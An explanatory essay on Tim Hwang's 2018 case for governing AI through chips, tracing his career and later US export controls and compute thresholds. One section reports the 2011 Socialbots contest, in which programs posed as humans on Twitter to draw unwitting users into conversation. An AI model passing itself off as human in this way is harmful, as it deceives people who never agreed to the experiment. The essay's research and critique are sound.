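# Tim Hwang's case for governing AI through computing power

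## Hwang's route to AI policy, and the hardware terms his argument uses

Tim Hwang is an American writer and researcher who works on technology policy. He was Google's global public policy lead on AI and then directed the Harvard–MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a philanthropic fund. His staff page at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists him as a senior technology fellow. (Timothy Hwang, the founder of the policy-data company FiscalNote, is a different person.) In March 2018, while a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, he published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about the chips behind AI. Government reports and press accounts of the time tended to mention compute, the processing power that chips supply for building and running AI systems, as one of several causes of recent progress without examining it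 further. Hwang argued that compute also affects who controls the technology, and that chips are easier to govern than data or software. Governing AI through chips has since become ordinary policy, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The paper is worth reading as an early version of the reasoning, written before anyone could check it against events.

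Hwang's early work was on internet culture, not semiconductors. In April 2008 the Berkman Center, Harvard's internet research institute, described him as a Harvard senior, one of its research assistants and the instigator of ROFLCon, a conference about internet memes and the people behind them. The Tech (2010), MIT's student newspaper, credits Hwang and Christina Xu with organising both the 2008 and 2010 events. By April 2009 he was a Berkman researcher, and the notice for his talk *The LOLCat-hedral and the Bizarre* (2009) mentions a group he was assembling to track the "environmental health" of the web's social layer. The Web Ecology Project began that June. According to co-founder Erhardt Graeff's *Web Ecology Project* (2009), it started as a for-profit venture and became a loose network of researchers who used Twitter data to study topics such as the Afghan election and the mourning for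 Michael Jackson.

### The socialbots experiments

The project's best-known work grew out of doubts about consultants who sold their skill at building online communities. Hwang and his colleagues wondered whether anyone could measure such claims, CIOL reported in a reprint from *Technology Review*. In *Experiments show how good they are at creating human interaction on Net* (2011), Hwang said he wanted to find out whether bots could have a "statistically significant and reliable effect" on how people connect and talk online.

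The result was Socialbots 2011, a contest in which three teams wrote programs to run Twitter accounts that passed for human. Two members of the winning team describe it in *Socialbots*, a 2012 magazine article by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis. All the teams targeted the same 500 users, who did not know about the contest. A team earned one point for each target who followed its lead bot and three for each tweet in which a target mentioned the bot. If Twitter disabled the bot, the team lost 15 points and could start another. Teams had two weeks to program their bots, which then ran for two weeks, and could change their code on a single day in the middle of the run. Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012) report in *When social bots attack* that the bots ran from 23 January to 5 February 2011, and that the organisers chose the targets semi-randomly from people who had an interest in cats or tweeted about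 them.

| Lead bot | Targets who connected with it | Replies, mentions and retweets | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| @JamesMTitus | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| @ninjzz | 99 | 28 | 183 |
| @sarahbalham | 119 | 17 | 170 |

The bot with the most followers finished last. The winner was a very simple program that won by drawing targets into conversation. It posed as James M. Titus, a young cat lover from New Zealand, followed all 500 targets, and posted cat photographs collected from Flickr. In the second week it sent targets random questions and answered any reply, some hours later, with a stock phrase such as "right on baby!" Some exchanges ran to half a dozen turns. A rival team launched an account called @botcops to warn people that James behaved like a bot, but the warning raised his score because so many targets then asked him whether he was one.

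Wagner and colleagues found that 202 of the 500 targets interacted with a bot at least once over the two weeks. However, 87 of them first did so on the second day, and the researchers suspect that some had software that followed back every new follower, in which case no person was fooled. The targets were also unusually easy to reach, since most tweeted more than once a day. Some of the bots' replies may not have been automatic. The rules barred human help, but Grossman (2012), in *Experiments with Socialbots*, reports from a talk by Hwang that one entry forwarded direct questions to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and sent back their answers. The larger problem is that points measured contact with a bot, not changes in opinion. Without a comparison group, they also could not show whether the targets treated one another any differently, although the winning team wrote that the bots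 had "succeeded in reshaping the social graph".

Wagner and colleagues drew a narrower result from the same data. They left out the early responders and trained programs to distinguish 76 users who had responded to a bot from 298 who had not. The best program was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People who talked with many others and used warmer language were more likely to respond, so long experience on Twitter seems to have given little protection. Their attempt to predict how much a person would interact with a bot largely failed.

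Hwang, Ian Pearce and Max Nanis then set up a company, the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation, and ran a second experiment to test whether bots could create ties between humans, which the contest had left open. They followed 2,700 Twitter users in nine groups of 300 for 54 days. They only observed for the first 33 days, then released one bot into each group for the remaining 21. The bots were programmed to retweet messages and introduce users by replying to one and mentioning another. Each bot gained about 62 followers on average, and new follows among the humans rose 43 percent compared with the first period. In one group, Hwang and colleagues wrote, connections grew at more than three times the normal rate, which The Daily Dot reported as a 355 percent increase. In its report, quoted in *Bots can shape social interaction* (Lebkowsky, 2012), the company described the work as the "first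 successful attempts" to shape the structure of online communities automatically, but acknowledged that the study was small.

Later analysis cast doubt on the 43 percent figure as a measure of the bots' effect. Hwang shared the data with researchers in Austria, and Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013), in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, checked what had happened before each new link. Among pairs of users who had not already been in direct contact, new links rose from 3.36 to 4.91 a day across all nine groups, an increase of 1.55. Links that followed an introduction by a bot alone came to 0.33 a day, and links that followed introductions by both a bot and a human came to 0.29. Even if the bots are credited with all the links of both kinds, they account for only about 40 percent of the increase. The rest followed a human go-between or had no visible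 trigger. The bots may have prompted activity in ways the data could not capture, or something else may have changed on Twitter between the two periods. Every group received a bot, so there was no control group to test these explanations against. Mitter and colleagues found "no evidence" that the bots caused the jump. However, the bots' share of new links grew when they extended the period of observation, so the bots may have had a slower effect.

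Grossman objected to the contest on other grounds. Hwang had raised the ethical question of what a bot should do when a person starts flirting with it, and Grossman replied that the ethical questions began much earlier, when the teams chose to experiment on real people without telling them. In the same talk, Hwang predicted that governments would cause more trouble by using bots to shape the social world around users than by censoring those users. He returned to this worry in his later work on disinformation.

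### From Data & Society to the Initiative

Hwang moved from bots to automation in general. In September 2014 Data & Society (2014), a research institute in New York, named him head of Intelligence & Autonomy, a two-year project funded by the MacArthur Foundation. He worked on it with the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. The project was to compare automated systems in finance, warfare, medicine and transport, and to look for rules and design practices that would suit them all. One result was the idea of the "moral crumple zone", which Hwang explained in an interview with Chalabi, in *A Guide to Infrastructures*. As a machine takes over more of a task, the human operator has less control but stays on hand, and so takes the blame when the machine fails.

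Another product was a study of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Economists had estimated that automation threatened 47 percent of American jobs or, by a different method, 9 percent of jobs across 21 countries. In *Regional Diversity in Autonomy and Work*, Rosenblat and Hwang (2016) objected that both figures treat an occupation as the same thing everywhere. Rosenblat interviewed and rode with around fifty drivers in the United States and Canada, whose dispatching and much of whose management were already done by software. A woman in Charleston drove because her new SUV sat unused. Others supported families or were waiting for a different career to start. A driver in Palo Alto who spoke only Mandarin completed a trip without trouble because the app gave the instructions. Automation had opened a job to him, while the forecasts counted only jobs lost. Drivers' motives also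 matter for politics, since people who drive as a hobby have less reason to join a campaign over pay. Rosenblat and Hwang call the fieldwork preliminary, and fifty interviews can show that such differences exist but not how common each type of driver is. They complained that forecasts "flatten" the story of technology and work, and Hwang used the same verb in 2018 about accounts of AI that reduce hardware to a quantity of processing power.

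By then he had worked at Google. A 2017 VentureBeat profile says he led its AI policy work for the two years before his next post. If so, he would have been there when the driver study came out in October 2016, with his Data & Society address on it. According to *Tim Hwang*, a biography from CSET, the Georgetown research centre he later joined, his job at Google was outreach to governments and civil society about AI's effects on society.

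Hwang's next post was at the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced it on 10 January 2017 as a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences to bear on the development of AI. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network contributed $10 million each, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta $1 million each. Hwang was director within the first year and still signed as director in Hwang and Cheung's *Announcing 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* in December 2018.

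MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT* reports that the fund's first grants, totalling $7.6 million, went to the two host institutions and seven smaller research efforts, with an initial focus on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The fund also supported Data & Society's Intelligence & Autonomy programme, which Elish then led. The fund's open challenge on AI and the news drew 500 applications, and in March 2019 seven winners shared $750,000. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2019), their projects included work against misinformation on messaging platforms, tools to help journalists search large document collections, and responses to AI-generated fakes.

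In October 2018, during the period when he wrote the chip paper, Hwang told Chalabi that companies such as Facebook and Google led in AI because they held the data and the computing power. He was "most bullish" on influencing the professional norms of the researchers they employed, rather than on chips.

### Training, inference and the chips that do them

The 2018 paper assumes some knowledge of how AI systems use hardware. Most of them are neural networks: large sets of adjustable numbers, known as weights, in successive layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a simple function *f*:

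*y*ᵢ = *f*(*w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ)

Training finds good values for the weights *w*. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs, with the weights fixed. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training takes, but a popular service runs inference all day for millions of people.

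The sums within a layer do not depend on one another. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and a chip with enough arithmetic units could do them all at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, has a few powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simpler cores that work in parallel. Engineers designed it for images, where the same calculation recurs for every pixel, and it happened to suit neural networks too. This became clear in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on two GPUs, entered the ImageNet contest in image recognition. AlexNet got its error rate below 25 percent, which Hwang notes no entry had done in the previous two years.

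GPUs are still fairly general chips, which makes them slower and less energy-efficient than specialized ones, because a flexible processor has to fetch instructions and move data for each step. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, avoids much of this work because its circuits are permanently built for one kind of calculation. However, if researchers move to a method that the circuits do not suit, the owner cannot change them. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a compromise. It is a grid of small logic blocks whose connections an engineer can reset after the chip leaves the factory, so it can be adapted to a new method. The adjustable wiring takes up space and uses power, so an FPGA is usually slower and less energy-efficient than an ASIC for the same job.

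The best compromise depends partly on whether the chip is for training or inference. A vision system on a phone has to conserve battery power, and one that steers a vehicle has to respond immediately, but neither limit applies while the system is being trained in a data centre. Google's early machine-learning chips handled only inference, and a later version also handled training. Hwang saw chips becoming more specialised even as researchers tried to build more general learning systems.

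Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of GPUs for AI, is "fabless", meaning it has no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia chiefly uses TSMC in Taiwan. An advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars, so few firms can afford one and many designers share the same foundry. The foundry depends on specialised machines from suppliers in other countries. A government can intervene at any of these stages through export controls, rules that require a seller to get official permission before shipping listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The list can include finished chips, the software used to design them, or the machines inside the foundry. The United States also applies its rules to some chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

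## The 2018 argument that chips are the most governable part of AI

Hwang begins his paper by criticizing how policy reports describe AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, attributes the progress since about 2010 to three factors: large datasets, better learning algorithms and "more powerful computers". A companion research plan recommends improved hardware, but only in the sense of faster chips. Hwang agrees that neural networks could not have succeeded without the growth in computing power, however much data researchers had. But he objects that two chips of the same speed can differ in how much electricity they use, who designed them and who manufactured them, and that these differences affect who can use AI and who can control it.

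### Specialised chips and where AI runs

Hwang expected specialised chips (FPGAs and ASICs) to ease the limits that power consumption and response time place on inference, so inference would spread from data centres to devices. He expected this especially in mass-produced goods, because ASICs are expensive to design and economical only in large numbers.

Hwang expected training to stay in data centres. Specialised chips had been poor at it, since many used less precise arithmetic than training needs and could not move data to and from memory quickly enough. These limits were already easing, and Google said that its Tensor Processing Unit ran training jobs 10 to 14 times as fast as its earlier equipment. But he thought training an advanced model would still take so much computation and energy that it would happen in a small number of large facilities, run or rented by those who could afford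 them. This prediction depends on the amount of computation, which Hwang had criticised other writers for dwelling on. It depends very little on which type of chip is used, since Google's new training chips were in data centres too.

The spread of inference had mixed consequences for civil liberties. A small camera could recognise faces even where the connection was poor, which helps surveillance. People with harmful aims could also run models on their own hardware and avoid cloud companies, which might notice them and cut them off. But a phone that sorts its owner's photographs by itself does not have to send them to anyone. Hwang did not predict which effect would be larger. He thought the economics of the chips would decide whether advocates could present the more private design as a practical option.

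Hwang also expected flaws to become harder to repair. When a model runs in the cloud, its developer can correct it once for every user. If a manufacturer has hard-wired the model into a chip, it may have to replace the chip in every device it has sold. Researchers were finding that many models gave biased results or were easy to trick, so Hwang expected companies to face pressure to test more thoroughly before release and regulators to place more duties on model developers.

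The hardware part of this argument is weaker than it looks. An ASIC's design fixes the kind of calculation it performs, but not necessarily the model's weights. Google rented out time on its own ASIC through its cloud service, which would make little sense if the chip could run only one model. A device with such a chip can receive a corrected model as a software update if it has a connection. Hwang named no product with a model permanently built into its circuits, but the case for checks before release does not depend on one. Once copies of a model run on millions of devices, its developer can no longer see how people use it or easily withdraw it.

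### Who designs and makes the chips

The longest part of the paper follows chips from design to manufacture. Hwang gave market shares to show how few companies were involved. (Confusingly, he calls designers such as Nvidia "fabless foundries".)

| Market | Period | Largest company | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Third quarter of 2017 | Nvidia, 72.8% | AMD, the remainder |
| FPGAs | 2016 | Xilinx, 53% | Altera (owned by Intel), 36%; Microsemi, 7%; Lattice, 3% |
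| Contract manufacturing | 2016 | TSMC, 59% | GlobalFoundries, 11%; UMC, 9%; SMIC, 6% |

The Nvidia and TSMC figures are narrower than the paper suggests. In the article Hwang cites, Fox Business' *Nvidia Is Running Away With the GPU Market*, 72.8 percent is Nvidia's share of separate graphics cards, a market the article describes in terms of gamers and PC buyers. Nvidia's share of all graphics chips, including those Intel builds into its processors, was 19.3 percent. Neither number measures the market for AI chips, which may have been more concentrated than either implies. TSMC's 59 percent, in Silicon Semiconductor's *Pure-play foundry market surges in 2016 to reach $50 billion*, is its share of sales by "pure-play" foundries, which only make chips for other companies. That figure excludes Samsung, which makes chips both for itself and for others, and counts simple chips along with advanced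 ones.

Hwang put the cost of an advanced factory at up to $20 billion. TSMC's chairman had given that estimate for a single planned plant, though EE Times' *TSMC's 3nm Fab Could Cost $20 Billion* (2017) reports it as "more than" $20 billion. *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report from which Hwang took many of his numbers, puts the cost of a state-of-the-art plant at up to $10 billion.

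American companies accounted for about half of world chip sales, but about three-quarters of advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China. Hwang reported that China accounted for 57 percent of world chip consumption in 2014 but had only around 6 percent of the most advanced plants in 2015. The Congressional Research Service found that nine of the 94 advanced plants, or nearly 10 percent, were in China. Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix owned three of the nine, and leaving those out gives 6.4 percent, which is probably the source of Hwang's figure. The International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2016) gives a lower estimate of demand, putting China's share of global shipments in 2015 at nearly one-third. On any of these measures, China needed far more chips than it could make. The gap was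 probably wider for AI chips, because "advanced" here refers to the size of the silicon wafers a plant handles, and the American plants that qualify include several that make memory or analogue chips.

Hwang then listed ways in which the United States had already intervened in the industry:

- **Export controls.** The Commerce Department reviewed sales of computers above set levels of performance to certain countries. In 2015 the government restricted sales of advanced processors to research sites associated with Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer.
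- **SEMATECH.** Fourteen American chip companies founded this research consortium in 1987 in response to Japanese competition. The Defense Department's research agency contributed about $870 million by 1996, and the companies roughly matched it.
- **The Trusted Foundry Program.** From 2004 the Defense Department and the National Security Agency paid for guaranteed access to chips from approved American suppliers, in practice mainly IBM.
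- **Blocked acquisitions.** The government stopped Chinese state-backed investors from buying the chip companies Lattice and Xcerra, and stopped Broadcom, then headquartered in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm for $117 billion.

These cases show that a government can act on chips, but their results were mixed. In June 2016, fourteen months after the restrictions on Tianhe-2's operators, TOP500 (2016), which ranks supercomputers, announced that the world's new fastest machine ran entirely on processors designed and made in China. According to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine*, the restrictions probably did not affect that machine's timetable, but they led to a more concerted Chinese effort to produce such chips. Hwang does not mention this response. He does say that economists dispute how much SEMATECH contributed to the American recovery, although most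 assessments are favourable. The Trusted Foundry Program ran into trouble when IBM, which had lost $700 million on its two main plants in two years, paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories. The government of Abu Dhabi owned GlobalFoundries, and American auditors found no near-term alternative supplier. An industry with few companies is easier to supervise, but a government that relies on one of them has few alternatives if that company leaves the business.

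Hwang drew on this history to predict that international rivalry over AI would "in large part" take the form of rivalry over the supply of computing power, since states compete over things they can control. China planned to put $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money into its chip industry, and its 2017 national AI plan listed the lack of "high-end chips" as a reason it lagged. The United States was making it harder for Chinese investors to buy American chip companies. By contrast, researchers published their methods openly, anyone could download the main software toolkits, and more people were learning to use them. Hwang expected rivalry over chips to make Taiwan's trade and investment policies more important, because American chip designers depended on Taiwanese factories and Chinese companies were recruiting Taiwanese executives.

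The precedents support this prediction better than they support a plan for governing AI. Each was an attempt to secure chips or chip companies for the United States or to keep them from a rival, and none regulated what anyone did with AI. Concentration also helps a government only if it has authority over the companies or influence over another government that does.

### Computing power in place of data

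Control over chips matters more if progress in AI depends more on compute and less on other inputs. Hwang thought research was moving that way. Collecting and cleaning data for a new task was slow and expensive, whereas companies could increasingly rent computing power. He described three kinds of research that used more computation to reduce the need for data.

Simulation replaces the physical world with a virtual one. Engineers can teach a robot arm to pick up objects by having a real arm make thousands of attempts, but this takes time, space and maintenance. They can instead run many virtual arms at once, practising on virtual objects, and then transfer the trained model to a real arm. This works only if the simulation is realistic enough. Hwang thought physical movement was easier to simulate than social behaviour or an ecosystem, where the underlying forces are less well understood.

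In self-play, a program generates its own experience by competing against itself. His main example was AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, which reached champion level at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without the records of human games that earlier versions of the Go program had needed. It starts with the rules and plays almost at random. Training uses the results to teach the network which positions and moves tend to lead to a win, and the improved network plays the next games. The method suits tasks in which opponents compete and a computer can determine the winner, so it does not transfer easily to most office work.

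Meta-learning, as Hwang used the term, automates the design of the learning system. Engineers normally choose a neural network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. A meta-learning program tries many architectures and keeps those that learn best, and some of its designs had beaten human ones on standard tests. A better architecture may need fewer examples, though meta-learning does not replace data directly. The search also takes extra compute, because it involves training candidate networks before the final model.

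Hwang used these methods to criticise forecasts of job losses. Such forecasts, including the 47 percent estimate he and Rosenblat had questioned in 2016, rated broad human skills by how easily a machine could take them over. Hwang pointed out that handling irregular objects in a well-lit room and handling them underwater may require quite different training data. If data is the obstacle, automation will arrive unevenly and speed up wherever computation can replace data. He named robotics, financial trading, online advertising auctions and military drones as likely cases. He added that a company able to automate a task may still not do so, since business habits and local history also matter.

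The other prediction was that companies with the most compute would gain market power. If a technology company can simulate farm machinery, a manufacturer's decades of records become much less valuable for building agricultural robots, and companies that already have a great deal of compute, such as Google and Facebook, can enter the market. Meta-learning could in theory counter this by letting companies without AI specialists design their own systems. But using it still took specialists and compute, so Hwang expected it to help the leading companies first. Other industries might end up renting AI from a handful of companies.

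This forecast is in some tension with his remark that compute was becoming a commodity, because owning compute should be less of an advantage if anyone can rent it at a reasonable price. The forecast needs a further assumption, such as that owners get compute more cheaply or in larger amounts, and Hwang gave no evidence for one. He also gave no figures for how much compute the new methods used or how much data they saved, so his examples show that substitution was possible in some fields, but not how far it would go.

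### The case for governing hardware

The governance conclusion takes up only a few pages, and some of its premises appear much earlier in the paper. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Building an advanced AI system takes compute, data, software and expertise.
2. Compute is becoming more important, because it can partly replace data and some of the work of experts.
3. A government can use one of these inputs to influence AI only if it can find out who has it and restrict their access.
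4. A few companies design and make advanced chips, in large factories that cannot easily move, whereas data, software and expertise spread more easily.
5. Chips therefore give governments a better point of control than the other inputs do.

Hwang wrote that hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored, and less able to evade" governance than software and data. He compared hardware with expertise when discussing international rivalry. The paper supports some of these comparisons much better than others.

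| Input | Centralised? | Easy to monitor? | Hard to hide? | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, in design and manufacture | Factories are, but chips in use may not be | Large data centres are, but small devices are not | Strong on concentration, little on monitoring |
| Data | Sometimes, in large companies | Claimed to be harder than chips | Claimed to be easier to hide than chips | Mostly assertion, with some evidence against |
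| Software | No, since the main toolkits are free | Claimed to be harder than chips | Claimed to be easier to hide than chips | Examples of free toolkits and open publication |
| Expertise | Scarce in 2018, but spreading | Not discussed | Not discussed | Examples of online courses, with some evidence against |

The comparison with software is fairly convincing, since nobody can recall a toolkit that thousands of people have downloaded. The comparison with data is less convincing. Hwang says that data is a barrier to entry that protects the companies holding it, and that copyright and privacy law can make it expensive or difficult to obtain, so some data is already centralised and legally restricted. He could reply that data is easy to copy and that a regulator would struggle to trace the copies, but he does not develop the point. The comparison with expertise has the same problem. He cites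 free online courses as evidence that expertise is spreading, but also says that the pool of qualified people was small enough to keep competitors out. If a few companies employed most of those people, a government or profession might have influenced AI through them. Hwang himself said later in 2018 that he had most hope for professional norms, although the paper warns that shared principles will become harder to enforce as more people use the technology.

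The claim about monitoring has the least support. Governments can easily see factories and learn of sales through export licences, but neither shows what a buyer later does with a chip. Hwang also expected specialised chips to let people run models outside the cloud, which would make misuse harder to detect. The argument is therefore much stronger for manufacturing and large-scale training than for inference. A month before Hwang's paper, Miles Brundage and colleagues had discussed monitoring in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Hwang cites on another point. They compared it with tracking nuclear material and suggested a public or semi-public database of the world's computing resources. They also asked whether such monitoring was feasible, whether it should include video game consoles, and whether some other input would be easier to track. Hwang did not address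 the proposal or the questions. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* still described monitoring through the hardware itself as unproven at scale.

Hwang proposed mostly familiar tools. Governments could use export controls and trade policy, subsidise a domestic chip industry as the United States had with SEMATECH, and ensure reliable access to compute for companies and public bodies. They could also use regulations and industry standards to favour particular designs for AI products, possibly including ones that keep personal data on the device. Hwang did not say which chips a government should control, which buyers it should refuse or how it should weigh the drawbacks. He presented hardware policy as a "useful addition" to other methods.

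Hwang also warned that the advantage might not last. Researchers were working on one-shot learning, which trains a model from very few examples, and on transfer learning, which applies what a model has learned in one field to another. Either could reduce the need for compute. A chip shortage might speed up this research by giving those without reliable access more reason to find methods that need less compute. He thought it more likely that advanced systems would keep needing a lot of compute, but he advised governments to allow for the possibility that they would not.

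Hwang's argument lacks several ideas that later became central to compute governance. He cited export rules that set performance limits for computers, but he did not propose a compute threshold for models, an amount of training computation above which a developer would have legal duties. He also did not propose a registry of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss both an international registry and the reporting of training compute. Hwang noted that training and inference were becoming separate markets for chips, but he did not consider using that difference as a control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) does, and proposes chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently.

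The largest gap in Hwang's account of the supply chain is the equipment inside the factories. Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon, and only a few companies can build them. The Congressional Research Service had named the Dutch lithography company ASML among the main equipment suppliers, but Hwang traced the chain back only as far as the foundries. He listed a blocked Chinese bid for the American business of Aixtron among his precedents, but described Aixtron as a semiconductor manufacturer, when it is a German company that makes machines for chip factories.

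## How the argument has fared since 2018

Hwang next proposed a plan that did not depend on controlling chips. In *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (June 2020), he argued that democracies should fund the kinds of AI research that suit them, so that they could keep up with authoritarian states in AI without giving up privacy or public consent. He called this a "terrain strategy".

### Steering research instead of restricting chips

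In the paper, Hwang started from four inputs to machine learning: data, learning algorithms, compute and talent. He then gave three reasons to think that authoritarian states have an advantage. They can collect data more easily, because they already run surveillance systems and face weaker privacy laws. They can deploy a system without public consent and improve it with the data it gathers. They also have a stronger motive to invest, since AI helps them control their populations. His example was facial recognition, where the Chinese company SenseTime gained face data and large-scale trials from its government work, while American companies faced critical research, hostile press coverage and city bans. Hwang acknowledged that some authoritarian surveillance projects had worked far less well than commentators claimed.

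Hwang wanted governments to fund three areas of research. The first was methods that need less real-world data. These included simulation and self-play, which he had described in 2018, and "few-shot" learning, in which a model learns from a handful of examples. The second was work that might win public consent by explaining how models reach their outputs, making them fairer, and training them without gathering everyone's data in one place. The third was research that makes AI less useful for social control. Small changes to an image can make a vision system misread it, and he suggested using such findings to create free clothing patterns that defeat facial recognition.

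Hwang wanted governments to pay for work that companies neglect, but companies were already doing some of the work he chose. He conceded that companies and universities were already studying how to fool AI systems, so he gave governments the narrower job of publicising the weaknesses and turning them into usable tools. He also warned that a technique for blinding a surveillance camera could work just as well against a system that detects cancer. He expected companies with plenty of data to neglect methods that reduce the need for it, such as self-play, yet his main example of self-play, AlphaZero, came from Google's DeepMind.

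Hwang expected the data-saving methods to bring only "narrow parity". As he had pointed out in 2018, they work only for certain kinds of task, so democracies would catch up in some applications but not others. The methods also tend to use more compute, so he called for universities and companies to have affordable access to it.

An export control is meant to deny a rival something it needs, whereas the terrain strategy is meant to make a rival's advantage matter less by steering research. Steering research requires no power over foreign factories, but it is slow, and the benefits are hard to keep to one side because a Chinese laboratory with ample data can read the same papers and use the same methods. The two policies could also reinforce each other, which Hwang did not discuss. If AI comes to need less data and more compute, a country cut off from chips is worse off.

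Six months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) had called the arms race framing "both wrong and counterproductive". They wrote that machine learning is a collection of methods with many uses, so it is unclear what winning would mean. They wanted the United States to lead in AI but also to talk with China and Russia about AI in nuclear command, and to work with China on standards and shared problems such as climate change. The 2020 paper keeps the concern for democratic values, but its language is more combative ("To win, democracies must..."). Beijing would also probably not welcome talks with a government that was helping Chinese citizens defeat state surveillance.

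### How compute became policy

The 2018 paper gave figures for the growth in transistors per chip, but none for the compute used in training. Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Sastry and colleagues give a slower doubling time of roughly six months for notable models since 2010, but that still amounts to a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. The computing power that a given sum buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and using more chips, which made the largest projects easier for governments to notice.

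The United States first used this approach on a large scale against China. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued rules covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, which was the stage of the supply chain that Hwang had left out (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A year later the bureau changed the performance limits and required licences for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rules on chipmaking equipment and foreign-made products.

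The most ambitious version, the "AI Diffusion" rule, came in January 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) describes it as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), notes that the 2023 licence requirement survived.

Policy then loosened. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The following month President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing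 Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications. Under its conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

Remote use had become the main gap in the controls. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), but a subsidiary could still rent from someone else. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres that could supply substantial compute to companies based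 in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and gives existing facilities 90 days to comply. The rule limits such remote use to 12 million units of "total processing performance" per data centre or linked group, unless the bureau approves more. Under the bureau's 2023 formula, that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips; by comparison, Amazon had announced a single cluster of 20,000. The administration, which was divided over chip sales, announced the rule in the week of a planned Trump visit to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

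Compute thresholds developed separately, as a way to decide which models deserve scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a replacement. California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in a law that took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. The duties for developers of such models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August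 2026.

### The later theory and Hwang's place in it

Sastry and colleagues turned the reasoning behind such policies into a general theory. They name four properties that make compute governable, three of which correspond to Hwang's claims that hardware is more centralised, easier to monitor and harder to hide.

| Property | Explanation in Sastry and colleagues | Counterpart in Hwang's 2018 paper |
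|---|---|---|
| Detectability | A large cluster needs thousands of chips and tens of megawatts of power | Easier to monitor, with little support |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can refuse others its use, but nobody can recall copied data | Harder to evade control, mostly asserted |
| Quantifiability | Regulators can count chips and measure their performance | None stated, though he cites export rules based on performance |
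| Supply-chain concentration | A few companies dominate chip design, manufacture and key equipment | More centralised, with detailed support except on equipment |

Later papers fill in much of what Hwang left out about monitoring. Power use and cooling make large data centres visible, but an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Even if regulators found it, they would need reports from the operator to know which models it runs.

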